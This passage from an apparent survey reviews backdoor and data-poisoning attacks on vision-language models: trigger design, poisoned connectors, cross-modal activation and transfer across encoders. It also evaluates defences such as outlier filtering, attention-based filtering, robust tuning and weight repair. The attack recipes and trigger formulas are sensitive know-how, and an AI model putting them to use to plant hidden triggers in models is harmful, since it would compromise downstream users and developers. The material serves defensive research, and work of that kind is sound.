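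Tests of usefulness carry over least from captioning to grounding, because a model can describe "a dog on a beach" perfectly and still draw the box around the wrong part of the picture. A normal CIDEr score therefore doesn't show that the model's coordinates are correct. Anyone who checks a model for use in a robot or a computer agent has to test grounding directly, on clean pictures and on pictures that may carry a trigger. This is especially important because a strange caption may make a reader suspicious, while an agent may click the wrong button before anyone has seen the coordinates.

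## Whether a trigger works on other data, models and input types

Most success rates so far come from tests in which one team chose the training data, the model and the test questions, and these usually matched. An attacker who publishes a poisoned dataset controls only the dataset. The victim may mix it with other data, fine-tune a model the attacker has never seen, and release the result to people who ask about cartoons or medical scans. A trigger that works only on pictures like the poisoned ones, or only with one vision encoder, will mostly fail under those conditions.

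### Training on one kind of data and testing on another

A domain shift is a systematic difference between a model's training data and the data it is later given. In *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift* (2025), Liang, Liang and colleagues studied how such shifts affect backdoors. They made six altered versions of the attacker's training set. For two of them, an image generator redrew the photographs, one set in an expressionist style with vivid colours and simplified shapes and the other in a "realist" style with cold, muted colours. For the other four, GPT-3.5 Turbo lengthened or shortened the questions or the answers. The researchers then fine-tuned OpenFlamingo on each poisoned set and tested it on ordinary photographs from COCO and Flickr-30K.

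They measured each shift by using CLIP to score how well every picture matched its text, then comparing the distribution of these scores with that of the original set. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, the redrawn pictures differed by about 0.6, the altered questions by about 0.4 and the altered answers by less than 0.3.

They also introduced a score called ASR-G, which simplifies to:

$$\text{ASR-G}=\min\left(\frac{\text{ASR after training on shifted data}}{\text{ASR after training on matching data}},\ 1\right)$$

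An ASR-G of 1 means that the shift did not weaken the attack, but the attack may still have been weak. For example, the supplement to *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift* reports an ASR-G of 0.93 on Flickr-30K for a text trigger that rewrites the question in the style of Shakespeare, after training on shortened questions, although the attack succeeded only 23.5% of the time.

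Redrawing the pictures did the most damage. These are the attack success rates (ASR) on COCO at a poisoning rate of 5%:

| Trigger | Change to the picture | Expressionist training pictures | Realist training pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | Faint noise over the whole picture | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Dual-Key, adapted to CLIP | Computed patch, used with a text trigger | 97.4% | 39.9% |
| LowFrequency | Faint low-frequency pattern | 51.5% | 1.0% |
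| InputAware | Computed pattern that varies with the picture | 32.7% | 7.5% |
| BadNets | Small noise patch | 7.7% | 14.3% |
| WaNet | Slight warping | 0.8% | 0.9% |

The models still captioned clean photographs well, with CIDEr scores of 82 to 84 on COCO, compared with about 87 after training on the original pictures. Their captioning ability carried over from redrawn pictures to photographs much better than most of the triggers did.

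The plain patch's failure is the most surprising, since its ASR-G implies that it worked almost every time when the training and test pictures matched. When Liang and colleagues mixed redrawn pictures with originals, the patch kept a high success rate as long as original photographs made up at least 10% of the training set. An attacker may therefore need only a few pictures that resemble the user's. The researchers conclude that a model trained only on redrawn pictures doesn't learn to separate the patch from the style around it. Their heat maps for photographs show that the model gave some attention to the patch but more to other parts of the picture.

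They attribute the greater damage from the realist pictures to a larger mismatch with the original data. Their measure of mismatch doesn't support this, because it is nearly the same for both styles (0.604 and 0.597). The measure is based on CLIP's image-text scores and evidently doesn't capture whatever made the triggers less effective on the realist pictures.

Changes to the questions mattered much less. On Flickr-30K, five of the six text triggers succeeded at least 96.9% of the time after training on longer or shorter questions. The exception was the Shakespearean style, which depends on the wording of the whole question. Changing the answers also had little effect on most triggers, and eight of ten succeeded more than 92% of the time on Flickr-30K. WaNet, which had failed after training on redrawn pictures, reached 96% to 97%. This makes sense because changing the answers leaves the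 trigger looking the same in training and in use.

Users can also change the context by putting worked examples before their question. In the VL-Trojan paper, Liang and colleagues gave OpenFlamingo up to four clean examples. The older image triggers became less effective as the number of examples grew, while VL-Trojan's success rate stayed high. Liang and colleagues suggest that the examples draw the model's attention to the picture's content, which weakens a trigger whose features are close to those of a clean image.

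### MABA and the competition with the picture

The domain-shift researchers draw two lessons from these results. The first is that triggers carry over better if they are distinctive and don't depend on a particular model or dataset. Distinctiveness seems to matter more than independence, since the plain patch depends on neither model nor data and still failed, while GCG, a text trigger of rare characters computed using the victim model, was among the most reliable. The second is that the trigger competes with the rest of the picture. A blended pattern weakens the evidence for the correct reply across the whole image, whereas a patch in the corner leaves the main subject untouched.

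Their own attack, the multimodal attribution backdoor attack (MABA), applies both lessons. Its image trigger is a set of half-transparent yellow ovals, which the attacker places over the parts of the picture that best support the correct reply. To find these parts, the attacker divides the picture into regions and uses an attribution method, which estimates how much each region contributes to matching a given text. This gives one mask for the correct reply and another for the target output. The ovals go into the area:

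$$m=m_{\text{correct}}-(m_{\text{correct}}\cap m_{\text{target}})$$

Suppose the picture shows a dog on a beach with a yellow ball, and the target output mentions a banana. The dog supports the correct reply, so the ovals cover it. The ball might support both replies. If it does, it stays visible because it helps the attacker.

The text version adds unusual symbols next to important words. According to the supplement, these are the nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and pronouns, which the attacker finds with software that labels parts of speech. Most words in a short question fall into these categories, so the choice is less selective than the method's description suggests.

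The next table gives ASR-G on three models. Each cell has one score for each of the two picture styles.

| Trigger | OpenFlamingo | Otter | BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain patch | 0.13 / 0.18 | 0.15 / 0.19 | 0.94 / 0.01 |
| MABA, image only | 0.81 / 0.77 | 0.82 / 0.80 | 0.21 / 0.26 |
| Dual-Key | 1.00 / 0.54 | 1.00 / 0.56 | 0.09 / 0.04 |
| MABA, image and text | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.17 / 0.15 |
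| Blended | 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.98 / 0.98 |

Liang and colleagues report that MABA raises the average score from 0.318 for the plain patch to 0.682. The scores in the table average 0.27 for the plain patch and 0.61 for MABA, which are both lower than the reported averages, but the gain is nearly as large.

MABA clearly improves on a patch for OpenFlamingo and Otter, but success on both is weak evidence that the trigger works on other models, because the two have the same type of vision encoder and language model. MABA mostly failed on BLIP-2, which is the better test. The researchers suggest that BLIP-2 is more robust because fine-tuning changes fewer of its parameters, but that can't be the whole explanation, since the blended trigger scored 0.98 on the same model.

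The blended trigger also has the highest average score. MABA's advantage over it would therefore have to be stealth, because a blended pattern covers the entire picture. But yellow ovals on top of the main subject are conspicuous too, and showing which trigger is stealthier would require comparing how readily people notice them.

MABA's best-known result, an ASR of 97% at a poisoning rate of 0.2%, comes from a separate test with 350,000 training examples from several sources, meant to resemble the large, noisy datasets that developers use in practice. The researchers report that all the attacks in this test, including the plain patch and the blended picture, reached up to 97% at that rate, so the result isn't specific to MABA.

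Although 0.2% is a low percentage, in a dataset of this size it amounts to 700 poisoned examples, six times as many as VL-Trojan used. That number is also between the 200 examples that were too few for a plain patch to work in *BackdoorVLM* and the 1,000 that were enough. This fits the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, although the models and training differed.

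### A trigger computed on the wrong encoder

An attacker who computes a trigger must choose a vision encoder to compute it on. Liang and colleagues computed VL-Trojan's image trigger on the victim's own encoder and on three surrogates, all other versions of CLIP. They poisoned the same 0.5% of the data as in their main test, first with the image trigger alone and then with an added text trigger.

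| Encoder used to compute the trigger | Image trigger alone | Image and text triggers |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 (the victim's own) | 99.94% | 99.82% |
| ViT-B/16 | 1.10% | 97.72% |
| ViT-H/14 | 0.68% | 99.64% |
| RN50 | 64.62% | 99.78% |

With ViT-B/16 or ViT-H/14 as the surrogate, the computed patch did much worse than the plain patch, which reached 37.30% in the main test without any computation. A patch that strongly affects one encoder may therefore have almost no effect on another.

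Similar architecture doesn't predict success either. The patch computed on RN50 carried over best, although RN50 is an older kind of network that builds up features from small neighbourhoods of pixels, while ViT-B/16 and ViT-H/14 are transformers like the victim's encoder. The paper doesn't explain this result. An attacker without access to the victim's encoder would have had no obvious reason to choose RN50.

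The text trigger is a short string of characters that changes the meaning of a question as much as possible in the eyes of a text encoder *ψ*. For sample questions $x_1$ to $x_N$, the attacker looks for a string *s* that minimises:

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\big(\psi(x_i+s),\,\psi(x_i)\big)$$

Here $x_i+s$ is the question with the string added. Characters can't change gradually as pixels can, so the attacker builds the string one character at a time. At each step the attacker tries every allowed character, keeps the few strings with the lowest similarity, and extends each of those in the next step. This requires only the encoder's outputs, and the attacker can again use a surrogate encoder.

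The combined results don't show how much the image trigger contributes. With ViT-B/16 or ViT-H/14, the image trigger hardly works alone, so the text trigger probably accounts for nearly all of the success. The text trigger alone succeeded only 0.96% of the time on the 3-billion-parameter OpenFlamingo at a poisoning rate of 0.25%, which seems to contradict this, but the higher rate of 0.5% may be enough for the model to learn it. In the domain-shift study, GCG's rare characters alone succeeded more than 99% of the time on OpenFlamingo at that rate, with training data from the same image-description set.

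A string of common characters was much weaker in that study. At 0.5%, a trigger made of short nonsense words succeeded 4.8% of the time with six characters and 54.4% with twelve. Both rates are below the near-perfect results for single words in *BackdoorVLM*, probably because OpenFlamingo keeps its language model frozen. A text trigger then has to be distinctive in the features that the model already produces, much as an image trigger does with a frozen vision encoder.

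If the attacker doesn't know the victim's encoder, VL-Trojan is therefore close to an ordinary text backdoor. This limits an attacker who can place a picture where the model will see it, such as on a web page, but can't edit the user's question.

### A poisoned connector that responds to pictures, sound and text

Some models accept sound as well as pictures. In *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) plant a backdoor through one kind of input and activate it through another. In this training-level attack, a supplier trains and publishes a poisoned connector for a particular public encoder and language model. The victim downloads the encoder and language model from their official sources and adds the connector.

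The attacker starts with a single example, such as a photograph, makes 49 variants of it by cropping, flipping or blurring, and pairs all 50 with the target output. The training set also includes 450 clean examples. Two extra loss terms keep the connector close to a clean one, both in its parameters and in its outputs on clean examples.

After training, the connector maps the 50 poisoned examples to a small region of its output space, and the language model responds to that region with the target output. The attacker summarises the region by one point, *c*. If $\bar z$ is the average of the 50 output vectors and $\bar r$ is their average length, then:

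$$c=\bar r\,\frac{\bar z}{\|\bar z\|_2}$$

The average of vectors that point in slightly different directions is shorter than the vectors themselves, and the factor $\bar r$ corrects for this. To activate the backdoor, the attacker takes any picture or recording and computes a small change that moves its connector output *z* towards *c*, by minimising:

$$-\alpha\cos(z,c)+\beta\,\|z-c\|_2^2$$

The weights *α* and *β* balance direction against distance. The attacker alters the input offline, then submits it with the prompt used in the poisoning.

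The researchers tested three models. PandaGPT and NExT-GPT use an encoder that represents pictures, sound and text in one feature space, while ChatBridge uses a connector that handles each kind of input separately. The table gives the share of inputs that produced the exact target sentence when the inputs were changed by the maximum amount allowed, which for pictures was a perturbation budget of 32.

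| Model | Backdoor planted through | Activated by picture | Activated by sound | Activated by text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PandaGPT | Picture | 99.5% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| PandaGPT | Sound | 74.5% | 99.8% | 98.5% |
| PandaGPT | Text | 92.5% | 95.0% | 99.7% |
| NExT-GPT | Picture | 99.7% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| NExT-GPT | Sound | 96.0% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| NExT-GPT | Text | 99.0% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| ChatBridge | Picture | 100.0% | 61.0% | not applicable |
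| ChatBridge | Sound | 89.0% | 100.0% | not applicable |

No clean input produced the target sentence on PandaGPT. The high activation rates depend on large changes, however. With the more common limit of 8 on the size of the change, pictures activated a backdoor planted through sound only 1.5% of the time on PandaGPT, 10.0% on NExT-GPT and 7.0% on ChatBridge. For the text column, the researchers altered the numerical representation of the text directly and never found actual words with the same effect, so a user couldn't type the trigger.

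A comparison with a clean connector casts more doubt on how much the backdoor adds. Without poisoning PandaGPT, the researchers optimised inputs directly to produce the target sentence, and succeeded for 81.5% of pictures, 98.5% of recordings and 99.2% of text representations. With a backdoor planted through a picture, the rates were 99.5%, 99.2% and 99.4%. For sound and text, an ordinary adversarial attack did almost as well. The backdoor does give the attacker a fixed point to aim at, so computing a new input requires only the encoder and connector, not the whole language model.

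### Activating a text backdoor with a picture

In *Under the Skin*, Wang and colleagues activate an existing text backdoor with an altered picture. The attacker needs both the original trigger and the model's parameters. Someone who poisoned a public dataset would know the trigger, but would need a copy of the finished model to calculate the picture.

The researchers planted text backdoors in models from the LLaVA, InternVL, Qwen-VL and Gemma families, using four kinds of text trigger and four target behaviours. In most of their tests, they did not compute an altered picture at all. They took a plain black or white image and replaced up to 10% of its vectors, at the point where these enter the language model, with the vectors of the trigger text. This tests whether the language model reacts to the trigger when it arrives among the image vectors. The table gives the rates for one text trigger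 with a refusal as the target:

| Model | Plain black image | With trigger vectors inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 5.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 2.0% | 97.5% |
| InternVL-3-8B | 10.0% | 82.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 6.5% | 51.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.5% | 23.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 10.0% | 9.5% |

The effect is real but varies between models, even within one family. Llama-3.2 resisted it, although the original text trigger still worked 98% of the time with a black image. Llama-3.2 processes image features through separate attention layers instead of placing them in the text sequence, so a trigger's vector among those features doesn't act as a word. OpenFlamingo also has separate layers for image features and may resist the attack for the same reason, but the study did not include it.

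An attacker who can submit only pictures has the harder task of finding pixels that produce the right vectors. The researchers tried this with 100 COCO photographs on each of eight backdoored models, adjusting each photograph up to 500 times. They found working pictures for five of the models. The success rate was 100% on LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-13B, 83% on InternVL-3-2B, 48% on InternVL-3-1B, and 4% on both InternVL-3-8B and one of the two Gemma-3-4B models. The three models for which they found no working pictures included both 7-billion-parameter LLaVA models.

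For comparison, they adjusted the pixels by calculating through the entire model, without using the known trigger. This worked on three of the eight models. Knowing the trigger therefore helped and reduced the computation in each round, but did not make the attack reliable. Their only evidence that the changes are hard to see is one example, which they chose because it showed an especially clear difference between the two methods.

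The backdoor also worked poorly in some of the models. After text-only poisoning, InternVL-3-14B gave the refusal for every ordinary COCO photograph, even without a trigger. A text backdoor can therefore work as intended in text-only tests but become obvious as soon as someone adds a picture.

### Larger and smaller models

The evidence on whether larger models are easier to backdoor is mixed. In the VL-Trojan paper, Liang and colleagues compared OpenFlamingo models with 3 billion and 9 billion parameters, whose language models come from the same family. Most of the attacks succeeded more often on the larger model. But the plain patch succeeded more often on a 4-billion-parameter version with a different language model than on the 9-billion-parameter one, so size was not the only influence. VL-Trojan itself succeeded too often at every size to show a trend.

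Huang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with their composite triggers. They fine-tuned three sizes of LLaMA, a text-only model, to label the emotion in short messages. These are the success rates when both trigger words were present:

| Stated poisoning rate | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B | LLaMA-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 28.1% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| 3% | 100.0% | 89.9% | 96.5% |
| 5% | 98.3% | 99.97% | 50.3% |
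| 10% | 99.9% | 98.2% | 100.0% |

They conclude that larger models need more poisoned examples for stable results, with about 3% enough for the smallest model, 5% for the middle one and 10% for the largest. They suggest that models with more parameters need more data to memorise the backdoor. But at 1%, the attack succeeded more often on both larger models than on the smallest. The evidence that the largest model, with 30 billion parameters, needs 10% also depends heavily on the drop in its success rate at 5%, which could be a quirk of one training run.

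The two studies measure different kinds of learning. Most of the triggers in the OpenFlamingo test only had to produce the target output, and fine-tuning left the language model frozen. Huang and colleagues trained the language model itself, which also had to learn when not to react. At 1%, incomplete or misplaced triggers set off the backdoor up to 16.7% of the time on the smallest model, 24.4% on the middle one and 39.4% on the largest. The larger models may have learned to link the trigger words to the target more readily, but needed more examples to learn the exact condition. That would reconcile the two findings, though three models are too few to establish it.

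Two newer studies do not settle whether model size matters. In *Under the Skin*, text triggers for refusals and negative replies succeeded at least 96.5% of the time without an image, on models from 1 to 14 billion parameters. But the fine-tuning data paired clean prompts with poisoned versions, which gave models of every size plenty of poisoned examples, and the success rates are too close to 100% to show a trend. Souly and colleagues found that their text models needed about the same number of poisoned documents at every size, which suggests that size matters little for a simple trigger. Their larger models also trained on more clean text, though, and none of their models had to learn a composite trigger or process an image.

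## Detecting, blocking and removing backdoors

A defender can look for poisoned examples in the dataset, change the training so that the model doesn't learn a backdoor, repair the trained model, or check inputs and replies while people use it. The choice depends mostly on what the defender has access to.

| When the defence acts | What the defender needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The dataset, and usually a model trained on it | Triggers that leave little trace in features or attention |
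| During training | Control of the training process | Triggers that survive the changes made to the training inputs |
| After training | The model's parameters, an earlier version and some clean examples | Backdoors already present in the earlier version |
| In use | Access to each input or reply | Triggers that lead to fluent replies that suit the picture |

### Defences built for image classifiers

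Some defences rely on an image classifier having a fixed list of labels. For each label, Neural Cleanse computes the smallest pattern that makes the classifier choose it, and treats the label as suspect if that pattern is unusually small. An LVLM can write any text, so there is no such list to check. Another method, spectral signatures, looks for poisoned examples whose features line up along one direction, as they tend to when the examples share a trigger and a target. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* argues that neither method suits its programmable backdoor, where triggers and targets vary. Spectral signatures might still work against a fixed patch with a fixed reply, and Neural Cleanse might help a defender who already suspects a particular reply.

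The same paper reports that its backdoor survived several defences, but some of those defences were poorly suited to the attack. Neural Attention Distillation repairs a classifier using feature maps from its convolutional layers. The researchers adapted it to the vision encoder of LLaVA-1.6, where it lowered the attack success rate (ASR) only from 92.0% to 89.3% and also reduced accuracy on the GQA question set from 60.5% to 57.2%. However, the poisoned fine-tuning had changed the language model and kept the encoder frozen, so the defence was applied to a part that the attack had not altered.

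A second test used Hidden State Forensics, which trains a classifier to recognise abnormal activity inside a model. After training on ordinary patch backdoors, the classifier detected at most 7.5% of 200 replies from the programmable backdoor. This suggests that the detector doesn't work on an unfamiliar kind of backdoor, though it might do better if trained on that kind. The test of Scale-Up, which checks whether a prediction stays the same as pixel values increase, may be the fairest of these. Scale-Up stopped an ordinary patch but left the programmable backdoor's ASR at 93.5% for noise with a perturbation budget of 16.

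### Outliers in web data

*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* tests whether poisoned pairs stand out in CC3M, a web dataset of about 3 million captioned pictures. The defender trains a CLIP model on the suspect data, uses it to compute features for every picture, and compares the pictures in random batches. In feature space, pictures with the same trigger cluster together, far from clean ones. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a batch of 1,024 that contains one poisoned picture has a 90% chance of containing no other. In that case, even the poisoned picture's nearest neighbours are clean pictures far away from it.

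The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) turns this into a score. For a picture *q* with *k* nearest neighbours, it is:

$$\text{SLOF}(q)=\frac1k\sum_{o\,\in\,\text{neighbours of }q}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

Here $d_k$ is the distance from a picture to its *k*-th nearest neighbour. If that distance is 0.9 for *q* and 0.3 for each of its neighbours, the score is 3. An ordinary picture scores about 1.

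Accuracy here is the AUC, the probability that a poisoned pair gets a higher score than a clean one. With a ResNet-50 encoder, SLOF had an AUC of at least 97.1% against all ten attacks tested. With a ViT-B/16 encoder, it ranged from 71.5% to 98.5%. The lowest figure was for clean-label examples, in which the attacker adds a patch only to pictures whose captions already name the target. That attack succeeded only 19% of the time on this encoder. A defender can filter the data with ResNet-50 and then train a different encoder on what is left. Methods designed for backdoored classifiers were less dependable. ABL, for example, had an AUC of 27.9% for patches with ResNet-50, below the 50% expected from guessing.

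False alarms matter little at this stage because a web dataset can lose many pairs without harm. Removing the most suspicious 1% of pairs was enough to stop the patch backdoor. In a dataset of 2.3 million pairs, that meant discarding about 23,000 to get rid of roughly 230 poisoned ones. Even removing 10% hardly changed CLIP's accuracy.

These tests cover the pretraining of CLIP, where the encoder learns the trigger. Much instruction tuning keeps the encoder frozen, and in that case a picture with a plain patch or a faint pattern might not be an outlier.

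### Filtering instruction data by attention

A patch trigger may be detectable in an LVLM's attention even when it isn't in the encoder's features. In *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that a patch trigger draws most of a backdoored model's attention. Their filter, Believe Your Eyes (BYE), uses this to find poisoned examples.

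The defender first fine-tunes the model on the suspect data, so that it learns any backdoor, and then runs it on the same examples. In each layer, BYE takes the attention $a_t$ that the start of the reply gives to each of the *T* image tokens and computes its entropy:

$$H=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}a_t\ln a_t$$

LLaVA-1.5 has 576 image tokens. If attention is spread evenly over them, the entropy is ln 576, or about 6.4. If one token gets 90% of the attention and the rest is spread evenly over the others, the entropy is about 1.0.

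Some layers separate clean and poisoned examples much better than others. BYE fits two bell curves to the entropies in each layer, with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, and keeps the layers where:

$$\frac{|\mu_1-\mu_2|}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}\ge 2$$

It averages each example's entropy over those layers, splits the examples into two groups and removes the low-entropy group. The defender then fine-tunes the original model again on the remaining data. The method needs no clean examples or knowledge of the trigger, but it roughly doubles the amount of training.

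Rong and colleagues poisoned 10% of each dataset with a small black square. They compared BYE with ZIP, which cleans each picture when the model is in use. Each cell gives the figure for LLaVA-1.5-7B, then InternVL2.5-8B.

| Dataset | ASR, no defence | ASR with ZIP | ASR with BYE | Poisoned examples BYE found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA (science questions) | 97.3% / 97.1% | 66.5% / 73.5% | 0.1% / 9.0% | 94.7% / 97.9% |
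| IconQA (diagrams) | 87.9% / 92.1% | 68.0% / 75.8% | 0.0% / 6.9% | 86.4% / 91.0% |
| Flickr30k (captions) | 82.8% / 76.6% | 6.6% / 34.0% | 1.4% / 12.4% | 80.3% / 82.0% |
| RSVQA (satellite images) | 99.9% / 99.8% | 5.8% / 10.3% | 0.0% / 7.2% | 99.4% / 99.8% |

BYE barely affected clean performance, while ZIP nearly halved LLaVA's CIDEr score on Flickr30k, from 71.0 to 36.9. On the satellite images, InternVL still gave the target output 7.2% of the time after BYE, which is puzzling because BYE missed only about 2 of the 1,000 poisoned examples.

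On Flickr30k, BYE missed about 197 of 1,000 poisoned examples for LLaVA and still stopped the attack. That fits the results in *BackdoorVLM*, where 200 examples were usually too few for a plain patch to work. A filter could miss far fewer examples if the trigger were computed. If it missed a fifth of VL-Trojan's 116 poisoned examples, 23 would remain, which was enough for an ASR above 80% on OpenFlamingo.

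BYE's tests also used only patches, including textured ones, patches at random positions and several patches in one picture. *TCAP* (2026), which presents another attention-based detector, describes BYE as having limited success against imperceptible triggers and patterns that cover the whole image. This would be expected from BYE's design, since attention in *BackdoorVLM*'s heat maps spread widely over a blended picture. A trigger word in the question may not concentrate attention on any part of the image either. *Beyond Static Cues* (2026) proposes a filter for image, text and two-part triggers, which requires a small set of trusted examples and a set of harmless altered pictures for setting the alarm threshold.

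### RobustIT and changes to the training

A defender who can't tell which examples are poisoned can still make triggers harder to learn. *Robust Anti-Backdoor Instruction Tuning in LVLMs* (Xun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes RobustIT, which does this for models whose encoder and main language-model layers are frozen. It changes how the small trainable parts (the connecting layers and the word embeddings) learn from the data.

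It first adds a consistency term to the ordinary tuning loss:

$$L=L_{\text{tuning}}+\alpha\Big(\big\|h(I)-h(A(I))\big\|_2^2+\big\|e(x)-e(B(x))\big\|_2^2\Big)$$

*A* flips the picture or shifts its colours slightly, and *B* drops words from the instruction or replaces them with synonyms. The connector's output *h* and the text embedding *e* should stay about the same after these changes. A flipped picture of a dog still shows a dog, but a trigger that depends on exact pixels or words may no longer work.

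RobustIT also switches off the half of the connector's feature channels that respond most strongly. Xun and colleagues observed unusually strong responses in poisoned models. They track each channel *d* with a running score:

$$g_d\leftarrow\beta g_d+(1-\beta)\,b_d\qquad\text{where}\qquad b_d=-\,\text{average of }|X_d|$$

$X_d$ holds the channel's values in the current batch. Channels with high scores, which are the quiet ones, stay on.

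The researchers tested the method on a version of Otter, an LVLM related to OpenFlamingo, with a language model of about 1 billion parameters. The poisoning rate was 1%. The table gives ASR without and with RobustIT.

| Attack | Flickr30k | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Plain patch | 13.9% → 0.0% | 15.6% → 0.9% |
| SIG | 26.7% → 0.0% | 32.3% → 0.9% |
| FTrojan | 60.9% → 0.1% | 60.5% → 1.1% |
| ISSBA | 84.8% → 0.0% | 81.4% → 0.9% |
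| Blended picture | 90.6% → 0.8% | 95.4% → 0.9% |
| Dual-Key | 99.0% → 0.1% | 98.6% → 0.9% |
| VL-Trojan | 97.2% → 3.4% | 99.1% → 0.4% |

A model trained without any attack scored about 1% on COCO, so most of these backdoors were effectively gone. Captions on clean data also improved, with CIDEr on Flickr30k rising from 36.1 to 54.1. Training took 14% longer.

It is less clear why the defense works. In a separate test against VL-Trojan on COCO, the consistency term alone cut ASR from 81.9% to 3.3%, and both parts together cut it to 0.6%. Switching off channels alone cut it to 8.0% with *β* set to 1 and to 7.0% with *β* set to 0.9. At 1, the formula never updates the running score, so the same channels stay off whatever the data contains, while at 0.9 the score follows the data. The benefit of switching off channels may therefore come more from losing half of them than from losing the overactive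 ones.

None of the seven attacks uses an everyday object or a mismatch between question and picture as its trigger. A football still looks like a football after a flip or a slight change of colour, so the consistency term might even help the model learn it as a trigger. The main tests also don't include an attacker who designs a trigger to evade RobustIT.

### Repairing a finished model

The simplest repair is to fine-tune the suspect model again on clean data. *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares this with its own method, Perturb-Select-Restore (PSR), on models whose backdoor was in the connector. The table shows ASR on COCO captions, first for LLaVA-1.5 and then for Qwen3-VL-8B. The baseline in the "random" column presumably restores randomly chosen channels.

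| Attack | No defence | Clean fine-tuning | Random | PSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain patch | 99.4% / 99.3% | 99.4% / 99.3% | 0.7% / 53.5% | 0.8% / 0.9% |
| TrojVLM | 93.5% / 97.4% | 93.5% / 97.3% | 3.4% / 67.8% | 1.6% / 0.3% |
| VLOOD | 98.7% / 91.5% | 98.7% / 91.8% | 34.1% / 22.4% | 0.3% / 0.0% |
| ISSBA | 97.2% / 91.3% | 1.8% / 0.0% | 20.6% / 38.3% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Blended picture | 95.4% / 91.7% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 1.8% / 16.4% | 1.5% / 1.7% |
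| WaNet | 92.4% / 95.6% | 0.0% / 0.1% | 16.9% / 47.6% | 0.6% / 0.0% |

Fine-tuning on clean data removed the backdoors for the three triggers that alter the whole picture but had no effect on the three that use a patch. This is likely because whole-picture triggers share many features with clean images, so fine-tuning overwrites what the model learned about them. Clean images contain nothing like the patch, so fine-tuning doesn't change the model's learned response to it. A defender who tests only with a blended-image trigger could wrongly conclude that clean fine-tuning works in general.

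PSR needs the connector's original public weights and a small set of clean examples. Restoring all the original weights would remove the backdoor, but also everything useful that the connector learned in fine-tuning. PSR therefore restores only some output channels. Liu and colleagues had noticed that small disturbances to a backdoored connector raise its loss on clean examples more than they do in a clean connector. They give each channel *i* a score $\theta_i$ between 0 and 1, multiply its output by $\theta_i(1+\delta_i)$, and solve:

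$$\min_{\theta}\Big[\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}L_{\text{clean}}(\theta,\delta)+\lambda_1L_{\text{clean}}(\theta,0)+\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i\Big]$$

The inner step finds the disturbance *δ* that does the most damage. The outer step lowers the scores of channels that increase the damage, while the middle term protects those the model needs. PSR then restores a fixed share of the lowest-scoring channels in each layer.

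PSR reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 1.7% or less in every case and lowered CIDEr, a measure of caption quality, by at most 4.7 points. On LLaVA-1.5, though, the random baseline did nearly as well against several attacks. CLP, a pruning method for image classifiers, also did nearly as well there, leaving ASR between 0.1% and 9.9% with slightly better captions than PSR. The evidence for PSR is stronger on Qwen3-VL, where CLP left ASR between 15.8% and 45.2%.

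OrthoPurify starts from the same materials. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use singular value decomposition to split $\Delta W$, the difference between the suspect weights and the original ones, into directions ordered by how much of the change each accounts for. They compared the top five directions with those from clean fine-tuning of LLaVA-1.5-7B. For each of the six attacks in the table above, most directions were within 30° of a clean one, but one was more than 70° away. Removing that direction cut ASR on COCO to about zero.

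A real defender has no cleanly fine-tuned model for comparison. Yang and colleagues make a rough substitute by training the original weights on clean examples for a few steps. Two steps with batches of eight were enough to find almost the same suspicious directions. With *D* holding the directions more than 50° away from the clean ones, the repaired weights are:

$$W_{\text{repaired}}=W_{\text{suspect}}-\Delta W\,D\,D^{\top}$$

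If one row of $\Delta W$ is (3, 4) and the suspicious direction is (0, 1), the repair subtracts (0, 4) and leaves a change of (3, 0). Yang and colleagues report that the six attacks had near-zero success rates on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B after the repair. They also report near-zero rates when fine-tuning changed the encoder or the whole model.

Two researchers worked on both papers, so the results are not independent. The OrthoPurify tests use a single fixed target phrase, which may be why one direction is enough to hold the backdoor. Replies that vary with the picture, as in *Phantasia*, could need more directions. Both papers test only captions and visual questions, so they do not show whether either repair would remove a backdoor that moves a bounding box. *Not All Tokens Are Equal* (2026) proposes a repair for a defender who knows nothing about the trigger or the target, or even whether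 the model has a backdoor.

### Checking inputs and the cost of false alarms

Someone who uses a model through a website can check its inputs and outputs but can't retrain or repair it. STRIP, a check designed for image classifiers, overlays other pictures on the input. If the prediction stays the same, a backdoor trigger in the input may be controlling it.

Huang and colleagues tested STRIP on their composite backdoor in LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned for visual questions. They overlaid 100 clean pictures on each input and recorded the largest share of identical answers. Among 100 triggered and 100 clean inputs, STRIP detected fewer than 30% of the triggered ones at a false alarm rate of 10%. They suspect that the question caused this poor result. For example, a model asked about the weather in a sunny photograph may keep answering "sunny" after someone overlays a picture of a kitchen, which makes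 the clean input look as suspicious as a triggered one. Huang and colleagues suggest that overlay pictures chosen to suit the question might work better, so this test may understate how well STRIP can work.

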